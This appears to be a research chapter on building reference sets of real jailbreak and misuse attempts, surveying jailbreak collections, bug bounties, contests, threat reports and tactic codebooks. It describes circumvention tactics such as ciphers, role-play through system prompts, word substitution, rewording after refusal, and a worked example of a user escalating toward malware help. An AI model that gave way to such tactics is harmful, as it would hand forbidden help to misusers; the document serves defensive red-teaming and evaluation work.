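Shen and colleagues built JailbreakHub from 14 sources on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. It covers December 2022 to December 2023 and contains 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 are jailbreaks. They identified the jailbreaks mainly through the tags users had given their posts. As a check, three people labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

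JailbreakHub is a good source of tactics but contains few complete attempts. *JailbreaksOverTime* relabelled its data and found that about a third of the entries were universal jailbreaks without a payload, and under 3% were universal jailbreaks with one. The paper discarded another 39% as long role-play scenarios written to obtain explicit content. This made sense for training a detector of universal jailbreaks, but someone building a reference set should keep those scenarios because they are real attempts at forbidden content.

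Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept posting and refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Until August 2023, most jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord, but from September over 75% appeared on websites. Anyone who collected jailbreaks only from Reddit and Discord might have concluded that interest in jailbreaking had collapsed.

Some people did not want their jailbreak prompts to spread. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found Discord posts asking readers not to share the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Jin and colleagues say that malicious users often keep working jailbreaks private. Nobody can count the prompts that never leave private chats, but because of this secrecy, public collections probably contain too many jailbreaks that developers already know about and too few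 that still work.

### Turning votes into frequencies

A collection of posts does not record how often people use each prompt. *JailbreaksOverTime* tries to estimate this from visitors' votes on the website JailbreakChat. It tracks the votes for 76 prompts across 188 of the Internet Archive's copies of the site, dating from February to December 2023.

They first estimated each prompt's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for every day, by drawing straight lines between one saved copy and the next. They treated a prompt as appearing on the day it gained the most votes, and ignored everything before that. Then they simulated ten uses a day. Each simulated user had an even chance of being a novice, who follows total votes, or an experienced user, who follows recent gains. The chance that a given use involves prompt i is therefore

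pᵢ = ½ · vᵢ / Σ vⱼ + ½ · gᵢ / Σ gⱼ

where vᵢ is the prompt's net votes, gᵢ is the number of votes it is gaining per day, and negative values count as zero.

*JailbreaksOverTime* assumes an even mix of novice and experienced users without measuring it, and its estimate of how common each prompt is depends heavily on that mix. Suppose the site lists only two prompts. The older one has 900 votes and gains one a day, while the newer one has 100 votes and gains nine a day. A novice picks the older prompt 90% of the time and an experienced user picks it 10% of the time. With equal numbers of novices and experienced users, the two prompts are equally common. The older prompt's share rises to 82% if 90% of users are novices and falls to 18% if 90% are experienced.

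The votes have other problems. JailbreakChat listed the prompts with the most votes first, so popular prompts were easier to find and could gain more votes. A prompt also kept its old votes after a developer blocked it, unless people came back to change them. Shen and colleagues report that the site stopped updating after May 2023. If so, people who voted in later months were choosing among old prompts, and their votes cannot reflect newer ones.

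Counts of posts, upvotes and uses also measure different things. People post a prompt when they have something new to share, and the post counts once however many people copy it. They upvote a prompt that worked for them, or perhaps one that amused them. They use a prompt whenever they want what it provides, which may be every day. Upvotes are closer to a count of people than of attempts, because each person can vote for a prompt only once. The 211 people who used the explicit-fiction prompt 3,903 times in WildChat could have given it at most 211 votes.

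Votes also don't measure how common a shared prompt is relative to everything else people try, because people don't upload plain requests to jailbreak sites, and a conversation that develops over many turns doesn't fit a reusable template. At best, the method estimates the relative popularity of shared templates among the people who use them.

WildChat overlaps with the voting record from April to December 2023, so a tester could check the method directly. Because people often paste these prompts unchanged, the tester could count how often each prompt appears in the log each month, and from how many users, then compare those counts with the shares that the votes predict. This would measure how well votes predict use, which is otherwise assumed, though only for WildChat's anonymous visitors.

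### What companies report from their own traffic

AI companies see misuse that never reaches a public log or forum. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In several cases, the individual requests looked ordinary.

Anthropic describes one case in which an account produced daily material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, as part of what it calls a covert Russian influence operation. Most of the content read like the work of a local journalist. The user also asked for employment contracts, job descriptions and a scheme for scoring staff. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scheme, the user relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. Claude refused to name real people as militants, and the user then switched to anonymous sources.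 Rewording a request after an objection is a way to get around a safeguard, but it does not resemble the templates on jailbreak sites.

In another case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and some were real journalists' stories that Claude rewrote with a political slant. Rewriting an article is among the most common chatbot requests. The misuse was the invented newsrooms and the hundreds of fake accounts that promoted them, which a judge reading one conversation would not see. An automated attacker that starts from a list of plainly forbidden requests will not produce a case like this.

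Hacking cases show a similar pattern in a larger sample. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The highest-risk actors often looked ordinary in the type and number of techniques they used. One espionage group received the maximum score with 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out most stages of an attack by itself.

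"Ordinary" here means ordinary for a banned hacker, and 69% of the accounts wanted help developing attack tools, mostly malware. The type of technique was also somewhat informative, since the 54 accounts that used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network scored about ten points above the average. The study mainly shows that a list of individual requests can leave out what makes an operation dangerous.

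The techniques in ATT&CK are things that attackers do to their victims, so this report treats them as payloads. Guru and colleagues provide useful data on what hackers ask for, but not on how often they use role-play, false credentials or no tactic at all. Anthropic's case studies show that serious misuse can consist of ordinary-looking requests, but the company chose them for being notable, so they can't be used to estimate how often each of these approaches occurs.

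The 832 accounts are also a selected group, chosen because Guru and colleagues knew enough about their activity to match it to the catalogue. Someone who asked two questions and left would provide little to match, so the sample probably over-represents busy, persistent accounts. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

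Even a company's own records can be wrong about who is responsible. One activist hacker in the September report worked for a month entirely through stolen access keys and mixed their own traffic with the legitimate owners'. Counting misuse by account would attribute some of it to the victims.

### Misuse that nobody noticed

A misuse report contains only what somebody noticed, and some tactics are easier to notice than others. If p(t) is the real share of attempts that use tactic t, and d(t) is the chance that someone notices such an attempt, the tactic's share of the records is

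r(t) = p(t) · d(t) / Σ p(u) · d(u)

where the sum runs over all tactics u. Suppose that 60% of misuse attempts are polite, plain requests, of which the company notices 5%, and that the other 40% use well-known templates, of which it notices 80%. Templates will then make up 91% of the company's records. Dividing each tactic's count by its chance of detection would recover the real shares, but the company would need to know how many attempts it had missed.

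Anthropic uses each investigation to build detectors for similar operations. This is sensible for preventing misuse, but later records will then contain more of whatever the company has already found. A developer who trained an automated attacker on those records would be testing its safeguards mostly against attacks they already detect.

When two detectors examine the same conversations, their overlap gives a rough idea of how much both missed. In WildChat, a classifier called Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages, OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05%, and both flagged 3.73%. OpenAI's tool therefore flagged about 46% of the messages that Detoxify flagged. If it catches the same share of all toxic messages, about 13.2% of user messages are toxic (6.05% divided by 0.46). Together, the tools flagged 10.46%, so both would have missed about a fifth of the toxic messages.

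This estimate assumes that the flags are correct and that the two tools' errors are independent. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the first assumption is roughly right. The second is doubtful because both tools probably detect crude language and miss the same subtle messages, which would make the true total higher than 13.2%. The estimate also leaves out any harm that neither tool is designed to detect. The version of OpenAI's tool that Zheng and colleagues used had five categories (sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm), none of which covers malware or fraud.

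A more direct check is to read a random sample of the conversations that no detector flagged, but detecting rare misuse requires a very large sample. If reviewers read 1,000 conversations and find no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 3,000 unnoticed cases in a million conversations. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 conversations and find no misuse.

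The reviewers would also have to recognize misuse. Someone who read one of the radio scripts from the Central African Republic might well have taken it for local journalism. Anthropic first identified that operation through a tip from outside researchers who had been investigating the people behind it.

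## Records from bug bounties, contests and hired red teams

Someone reading a chat log has to guess what the user wanted and whether the model's answer would have helped. An organized test removes most of this guesswork because the organizer hands out the forbidden requests and a judge checks whether the participants got what they were after. The participants are also often skilled people who keep trying for hours.

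In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each weakness they report. In a contest, people compete for prizes on set challenges. Members of a hired red team get paid for their time, whether or not they find anything. These differences matter for a reference set because people put their effort into whatever the organizer rewards.

### Anthropic's bounty for Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues ran a two-month bounty on a prototype of their classifiers, which guarded a June 2024 Claude model. They gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and asked for one universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten. A language model graded each answer against a list of key facts drawn from a helpful-only model's answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half the helpful-only model's average score.

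Anthropic paid $95,000 in total and up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak unlocked. Participants knew how the system was built. After a first submission, they learned which answers had passed, and for most of the program they could then try once more.

About 800 people applied. Claude 3 Opus scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, nearly all of them high-scoring applicants. Screening for ethics is sensible when the questions concern weapons, but it also removes the people who most resemble serious misusers. Of those invited, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times.

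Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They counted the time intervals in which each person sent a query, and set the interval length so that the totals matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. If those participants exaggerated, the estimate is too high. The estimate comes to about 26 hours per active participant, at an average of $20 an hour.

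Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine unlocked more than six of the ten questions, and none unlocked all ten. Over 30 reports unlocked the easiest question and only four unlocked the hardest, so a reference set should record both the question and the tactic used in each attempt.

In the survey, participants described tactics including role-play, encoding, text inside images, well-known templates, gradual escalation over many turns, and splitting a task into innocent-looking parts. Some used other language models to help. The list is useful for checking coverage, but Sharma and colleagues do not report how often people used each tactic.

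The most successful reports relied on rewording a question until it seemed harmless and on getting very long answers that happened to mention many of the listed facts. Sharma and colleagues read these answers and found that many lacked the details someone would need to act on them. They concluded that participants had mostly beaten the grader rather than the classifiers.

This is a problem for anyone using the reports as examples of misuse. Real users also reword requests to sound harmless, as the operator of the Central African radio station did. But someone who wants a working answer has no reason to reword a question until its meaning is gone, which only makes sense if a grader rewards matching facts.

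The prototype's strictness probably encouraged this too. It refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so participants had to avoid language that a normal product would accept.

The terms of the bounty also discouraged some reports. Anthropic announced rewards for "novel, universal" jailbreaks, so a participant who got through with a familiar template had less reason to report it, even though many real users paste such templates.

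The blogger Simon Willison objected to the goal of a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that a non-expert building a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. That is a reasonable basis for a safety test, and the bounty did pay for partial successes. But Willison's objection is important for a reference set, because many people want the answer to only one question and don't need a method that works on ten.

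### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic put an improved version of the system online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. On the third day, the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

According to Anthropic's account, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants passed them in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic, describes another participant's jailbreak as borderline universal and reports that the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

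Anthropic counted 339 participants, over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Participants averaged about 11 hours and nearly 900 chats each, or one chat every 45 seconds. At this pace, people were probably resending small variations of the same prompt, and some may have used scripts.

The number of participants also equals the number who passed the first level, so anyone who gave up on the first question seems to be missing from the count. People who give up quickly may be very common among real users.

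Anthropic lists four especially successful tactics: ciphers and other encodings, role-play, replacing dangerous words with innocent ones, and prompt injection. The role-play often came through the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. People using an ordinary chat app usually cannot write a system prompt, so a tester who copied this tactic into a simulation of app users would give the simulated users access that real ones usually lack.

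The successful tactics also differ from those in the earlier bounty, where rewording worked best. The classifiers, questions and grading had all changed, so it is impossible to tell which change was responsible. Still, two tests by the same company, months apart, produced different winning tactics, so a list of winners from one test is weak evidence about what will work for a product's users.

Anthropic mentions two ways the challenge was easier than real misuse. Participants had an automatic grader, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix the weakness, so few real misusers could count on 900 chats without interruption.

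### Later bounties and a change in pay

Cunningham and colleagues report four further rounds of red teaming, each against a different version of the classifiers. Participants had eight questions, and a finding counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 attempts |
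|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last round took an estimated 1,736 hours and produced one finding in 198,000 attempts. This result is encouraging, but the apparent improvement over the two-stage version could easily be chance. At the two-stage version's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 1.7 findings on average, and one or none about 48% of the time.

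The rules also changed. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the last two rounds in the table, Anthropic raised the maximum to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, and added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old four, with their grading lists, for practice.

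These changes make sense if the aim is to find the most dangerous jailbreaks, but they give someone with a trick that works on only two questions less reason to report it. Narrow tricks would become rarer in the reports even if people used them as often as before. A tester who compared reports from before and after the change might mistake the effect of the new pay scale for a change in how people attack.

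About 1.7 million attempts across the four rounds produced 21 high-risk findings. The other attempts contain most of the information about what people try, including everything that failed. Anthropic has those attempts in its logs, but outsiders have only summaries.

Even in a bounty, the organizer cannot be sure of every participant's motive. Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because others might have been using the free access for something else. This filter is practical, but it could exclude very careful attackers who rarely triggered the classifiers, and they would be among the most valuable people to have in a reference set.

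### A collection of 28 jailbreaks

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study of how much jailbreaks impair a model's answers. All four authors work at Anthropic and so had access to jailbreaks that outsiders rarely see. Their catalogue attributes 15 to bug bounties, five to red-teaming organizations (the British and American government AI institutes), seven to research papers and one to a public post. Nineteen are based on ciphers, and the rest use tactics such as role-play, prompt injection and computer-generated strings of text.

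About two-thirds of the jailbreaks in this collection use ciphers, but the share among real attempts could be much lower or higher because the collection leaves out failures. Suppose people make 950 attempts with ciphers, of which 2% succeed, and 9,000 with other tactics, of which 0.1% succeed. The successes will be 19 cipher jailbreaks and nine others, as in this collection, although ciphers account for under 10% of attempts. If the success rates are reversed and people make 19,000 attempts with ciphers and 450 with other tactics, the successes will again be 19 and nine, but ciphers will account for 98% of attempts.

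Real collections are an even worse guide to how often people use each tactic. Like a forum post, a jailbreak counts once in the catalogue however many people used it. Zhu and colleagues also chose the jailbreaks to cover a wide range of techniques, which means deliberately including rare ones.

Every jailbreak in the collection had to work as a fixed template that can be filled in without a language model. This rule excludes conversations in which a person reads each reply and decides what to try next. Participants in the first bounty reported using such gradual approaches, so their absence from the collection is not evidence that people avoid them.

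The target probably also helps explain why 11 of the 15 bounty entries rely mainly on some kind of encoding. Anthropic's bounties tested classifiers that scan text for harmful content, and encoding the text is an obvious way to evade them. People attacking a product without such classifiers would have less need to encode their text. In WildChat, the most copied jailbreaks included explicit fiction and a character without rules.

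Zhu and colleagues add that most of the 28 entries no longer defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. The collection is still useful for checking coverage. If an automated adversary produces nothing similar to a dozen of these entries, it is missing tactics that skilled people have used. The tester can find this out without knowing how common those tactics are.

### Paying for the shortest prompt

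The contest that Nasr and colleagues held in 2025 shows how rules shape a record. Over 500 people attempted prompt injection against AI agents, and the rules rewarded short prompts. The shortest successful prompt for each challenge won $200. Each successful prompt also scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used, and the highest total scores won prizes ranging from $8,000 for first place to $250 for seventh.

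The deduction was fairly mild. A successful prompt of 555 tokens, the average length of the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub, would score 4,445 points, while one of 50 tokens would score 4,950, or 11% more. The $200 prize had a stronger effect because it depended on length alone, so someone who had already succeeded with a long prompt had good reason to keep shortening it.

The rule was a good way to get people to keep improving their prompts, as Nasr and colleagues wanted, but it makes prompt length useless as a measure of how people normally write. It probably also filled the log with near-copies. If someone found one working prompt and then submitted 20 shorter versions that also worked, the log would contain 21 successes from a single idea.

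An odd pattern in the contest's success rates fits this explanation. Nasr and colleagues ran each challenge with and without a defence. In 17 of the 30 pairings of a model with a defence, a larger share of attempts succeeded with the defence than without it. For one model, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%.

It seems more likely that different people tried the two versions, or that they resubmitted prompts they already knew would work, than that the defence made the model easier to attack. Nasr and colleagues warn that most attempts in such a contest may come from beginners, or from people who submit repeatedly, perhaps with a script. A tester who wants tactic frequencies from a contest should therefore remove near-copies and count both the people who used each tactic and their attempts.

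### Contestants who automate their attacks

Some attempts in a contest log come from programs. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studies Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems, often by getting a chatbot to reveal a secret string of text. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

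Unlike a collection of bounty reports, the Crucible logs include failures, which make up 98% of attempts. The median participant made 18 attempts, while one person made 37,698, over a sixth of the total. Over a quarter of all attempts were on a single challenge that almost nobody solved. Any count of tactics by attempt would therefore mostly describe that challenge and a few very persistent people.

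To find automation, Mulla and colleagues divided the logs into sessions, each a run of attempts by one person on one challenge with no gap longer than five minutes. Simple rules sorted the obvious cases, such as counting a session with more than 40 queries in a minute as automated. A trained classifier then selected doubtful sessions for two language models to judge.

The paper's headline figure of 5.2% matches the share of participant-challenge pairs that involved automation, which is 347 of roughly 6,600, as participants tried about four challenges each. The paper describes the figure as the share of users who automated their attacks and, in one place, as the share of attacks. In over half of the 347 pairs, the participant also made attempts by hand. Automation was involved in 4.4% of sessions.

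The automated share is probably much higher when counted by attempt. The 18,944 manual sessions averaged 8.0 attempts each, or about 152,000 attempts altogether. This leaves about 63,000 attempts, or 29% of the total, for automated sessions. The estimate is rough because the published figures conflict. Mulla and colleagues also give an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session, but with 868 such sessions this would come to about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the logs contain. The labels are also uncertain, since one judge model classified 580 sessions as automated and the other classified 881.

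A tester who treats such a log as a record of human behaviour will be comparing the automated adversary partly with other programs, which could make it look more human than it is. But deleting the automated sessions would remove some of the most successful contestants. People who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried it on, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Part of this difference may come from determination, since someone who bothers to write a script has probably decided to keep going.

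It is better to label automated sessions and decide later whether to include them, depending on the target population. Crucible supplied sample code for automating attacks, so automation may be more common there than among the users of a chat app. Crucible's logs could be closer to reality for a coding tool whose customers connect to the model through their own programs.

Extracting a secret string from a chatbot also differs from getting its help with a weapon. The string is harmless, so a chatbot protects it only on its developer's instruction, whereas a refusal to help with a weapon also comes from safety training. Tactics that overcome the first kind of refusal may not overcome the second.

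Newer contests may be even less like chat. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for a contest now designed around AI agents. The contest's logs may be good for testing agents but poor for testing a chatbot that cannot take actions.

### Hired red teams and the biases of each source

Paying people for their time removes some of the distortions that prizes create. A salaried tester can continue with an approach that will probably fail, which a bounty hunter might reasonably abandon after 30 hours without a result. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although no bounty participant had found one that matched an unguarded model's level of detail. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools.

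This is a good reason to hire experts to find out whether the safeguards can be bypassed, but it also makes their logs less typical of ordinary misuse. Organizations such as Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the British institute tested other prototypes of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic thanks them in its account of the challenge but doesn't describe what they tried. A developer that hires a red team should ask for the complete logs, including the failures, because a final report on the successes would have the same defect as the collection of 28.

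The table compares the usual form of each record with what real users do. Individual programs vary, and the entries for real users are the least certain.

| | Bounty reports | Contest logs | Hired red-team logs | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Payment for a qualifying finding | Prizes, ranking or practice | Salary or fee | Curiosity, sexual content, fraud, politics or serious harm |
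| Skill | Often screened, mostly experienced | Beginner to expert | Professional | Mostly unknown, probably very mixed |
| Effort | Often tens of hours | A few attempts to tens of thousands | Paid hours, sometimes with automated tools | Often one or a few attempts, sometimes months |
| Payload | Set by the company | Set by the organizer, often a harmless substitute | Usually set by the client | Chosen by the user |
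| Failed attempts recorded | No, except in the company's own logs | Often | Only if the client asks for them | Yes in full chat logs, but without labels |
| Access | Often an unreleased system, with feedback from a grader | A test site with quick scoring | Often an unreleased system and inside knowledge | The released product, with no grader and a risk of losing the account |

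## Coding real and synthetic attempts in the same way

A chat log holds whole conversations, a bounty report describes one polished success, and an attacker pipeline produces transcripts that follow an outline. To compare them, a tester has to turn them all into the same kind of record. Researchers call this coding. A coder reads each attempt and labels it using a codebook, which lists possible tactics and rules for recognizing them. Careless coding can create a false difference between two sets of attempts or hide a real one.

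### Messages, conversations, people and campaigns

A coder who labels single messages can point to the exact words that show a tactic, but may miss gradual escalation because each message can look harmless. Labelling whole conversations preserves the escalation. Some misuse is visible only across a campaign, meaning all the conversations that serve one operation, as with the covert radio station in the Central African Republic.

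Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, built PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections. They label each turn of a multi-turn attack separately and leave out how the turns are arranged. This suits their purpose of describing how attackers word an injected instruction. A tester who applied the same rule to chatbot misuse would miss one of the most important tactics, spreading a request over many turns.

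The safer approach is to label each message, add conversation-level labels for tactics that develop over several turns, and record the account and campaign behind each conversation, so that the tester can later count by any of these units. Synthetic attempts have no person behind them, and the nearest equivalent is the seed request or the attacker run that produced them. If 500 synthetic conversations all imitate one early success, they resemble one persistent person's attempts more than attempts by 500 people.

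Double-counting can also occur in human records. *Guarding the Guardrails* counts 1,364 "branches" of conversation from 48 students, about 28 each. If a student went back, edited a message and carried on, two branches would share an opening, and any tactic in that opening would count twice.

### Setting the payload aside

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) classifies jailbreaks separately by technique and by intended harm, and a comparison of tactics needs the same separation. If real users mostly want erotica and the synthetic attempts are mostly about weapons, the two sets will score as very different on any similarity measure that includes the requested content, even if both rely on the same kind of role-play.

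Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into 444,498 distinct attack instructions and, where possible, split each one into a reusable template and the payload it carried. The split is not always possible, because someone who misspells, translates or encodes a request changes the words of the payload itself. Masking the payload would then also hide the evidence of the tactic, so the coder should label the tactic from the full text before masking anything.

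Plain requests also need care, because removing the payload leaves nothing behind. A program that removed duplicate templates would merge thousands of plain requests into a single blank record, and the most common kind of real attempt could almost disappear from the data.

### When thousands of attacks share one idea

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how useful a large collection of successful attacks is. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 prompt-injection practice tasks. PISmith broke 385 tasks with 7,132 working attacks, and RL-Hammer broke 187 with 4,282, roughly 20 working attacks per broken task in each case.

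He and colleagues then trained a separate copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. The most successful kind hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks, the larger collection, in 19 of 40 test tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

The team repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, and the larger collection did worse in three of the four settings. However, the finding depends heavily on the first setting, because the differences in the others were only one or two tasks out of 40, and on the second model the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks). Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team had picked test tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the unprotected Qwen3-4B.

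He and colleagues blame repetition. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns more reward by reusing the trick than by looking for another. Both attackers had features meant to encourage variety, but these affected the text rather than the strategy. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the attacker could pass its variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

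To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out task details. An algorithm condensed the descriptions into a dictionary of strategies, and another model graded how well the dictionary explained a set of unseen attacks, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising early in training. An attacker that He and colleagues rewarded for finding new strategies reached about 0.60.

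This supports the explanation only indirectly. The score measures overlap with one set of unseen attacks, so an attacker that kept finding strategies absent from that set would also seem stuck. The news headline's claim of the same injection "thousands of times" is stronger than a coverage score can support.

The number of attacks in a synthetic set doesn't show how varied they are, because many may use the same strategy. Text matching can find copies with small edits, but finding one strategy in many different wordings requires labeling each attack by strategy.

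Deleting near-identical copies is not always right. Damianakis and Psounis excluded one email-attack contest from their main frequency counts because its near-identical templates would have dominated them. That makes sense for a survey of techniques, but in a chat log, copies show what people do. If they were deleted, WildChat's most copied jailbreak would count only once. It is better to group near-copies under one template and record how many attempts and how many people used it.

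The tester should keep the counts for the synthetic set as well. If the final success rate averages over all 7,132 attacks, a strategy that accounts for 5,000 of them largely determines the result.

### Three codebooks

*Guarding the Guardrails* sorts tactics into seven families. It adds a category for conversations that use no technique and another for automatic attacks, which use text strings that earlier researchers found by computer search. Its counts come from students' attacks on Minerva-7B, a small Italian model.

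| Family | Conversations | Share of 1,364 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Overload and distraction | 289 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| No technique | 110 | 8.1% | 6.4% |
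| Automatic attacks | 51 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

"Data poisoning" here means planting false facts, bad examples or a gradual escalation in the conversation. It does not involve the model's training data.

The shares add up to 180% because a conversation can have several labels, which show when people combine techniques. The counts cast some doubt on the paper's suggestion that people do this because it works better. Successful conversations averaged 1.78 labels from the table, compared with 1.80 for all conversations. This comparison is crude, since it ignores combinations within a family and mixes tasks of different difficulty.

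Two of the categories would cause problems when comparing human attacks with automated ones. The seven families describe how an attack works, but "automatic attacks" describes where it came from, so a coder who used that label would be coding the attack's source into the data. The definition of "no technique" is unclear because the paper says it covers participants who succeeded by asking directly, yet 103 of the category's 110 conversations failed. A codebook for real misuse needs to state that plain requests belong in this category whether or not they work.

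The benchmarking consortium MLCommons sorts attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*). It gives each prompt exactly one label, for its dominant mechanism. The four families of attack are perturbation (small changes of wording or spelling), encoding abuse, overt carriers (such as role-play and commands to ignore the rules), and composition and ordering. These divide into eight categories and seventeen narrower types.

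In a summary of the work, MLCommons (2026) argues that inconsistent labels and informal collections of attacks make claims of coverage hard to justify to auditors. With one label per prompt, the shares add up to 100% and each type has its own success rate. But Maple and colleagues leave out prompts in which no mechanism clearly dominates, along with all multi-turn attacks. If skilled people tend to combine tactics or work gradually, a comparison under these rules would omit much of what they do.

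The codebook also affects which differences a tester can see. *Guarding the Guardrails* puts misspellings, paraphrases and ciphers in one family, while MLCommons separates changes of wording from encoding. But MLCommons groups role-play with commands to ignore earlier instructions, which *Guarding the Guardrails* puts in different families. An attacker model that used too much role-play and too few of these commands could therefore look well matched to real attempts if the tester compared only MLCommons's four families.

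Maple and colleagues built their categories from publications and public lists of attacks, and gave priority to attacks with measured evidence of success. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but people seldom publish clumsy attempts that rarely work, so some of what ordinary users try may have no category.

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models and asked many of them to demonstrate their attacks. The interviews took place between December 2022 and January 2023. Three coders marked over 2,000 passages with 265 tags, which the team developed into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. The strategies fall into five groups: language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fictionalizing and stratagems.

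Interviews reveal things that a transcript leaves out, such as why someone abandoned one approach for another. The interviews by Inie and colleagues provide little evidence of how common each technique is, because the researchers recruited people prominent in online discussions and then asked them to suggest other participants. The participants mostly acted out of curiosity or for fun, and the study defines their activity as non-malicious. A tester can use the study's list of techniques to look for missing tactics, but can code attempts only for techniques that leave a trace in the text, since nobody can interview an attacker model about its motives in the same way.

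### A conversation that combines tactics

Suppose someone wants a chatbot's help with malware. They begin with general questions about computer security. Next they say they teach a course on the subject and need an example, and the chatbot refuses. They then ask for a scene in a novel where a character explains the same thing. When the chatbot refuses again, they repeat that request with some of the sensitive words misspelled.

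*Guarding the Guardrails* would place the novel under impersonation and fiction, the misspellings under encoding, and the gradual approach under data poisoning. Coders could reasonably disagree about the teacher. One might choose persuasion because the user claims authority, while another might choose "benign context framing", which is part of the impersonation family and covers requests presented as academic work. The first coder would count four families in the conversation, and the second would count three.

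A boundary rule can settle this. PIAtlas classifies a claim about the real speaker or a real-world purpose as social engineering, and a fictional world as scenario framing. Under that rule, the teacher goes under persuasion and the novel stays under fiction. The choice of rule matters less than whether coders apply it to both sets.

MLCommons would exclude the conversation because it has several turns. If a tester had only the final message coded, the coders would have to decide whether the story or the misspelling dominates, and if they couldn't, that message would be excluded too. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate category for mixed attacks, which would keep the attempt in the data but not record which techniques it mixed.

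When comparing real and synthetic attempts, it is best to record every tactic in each attempt, with the words that show it. Damianakis and Psounis found that the median template in their benchmark data used three techniques, so a single label would lose a lot of information. If the tester needs shares that add up to 100%, each combination of tactics can be its own category, or an attempt that uses four tactics can count as a quarter of an attempt for each.

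Comparing how often each tactic appears can miss differences in how tactics are combined. For example, half of real attempts might use only role-play and the other half only encoding, while half of synthetic attempts use both and the rest use neither. Each tactic would appear in 50% of both sets, even though no real attempt would use the same combination as a synthetic one.

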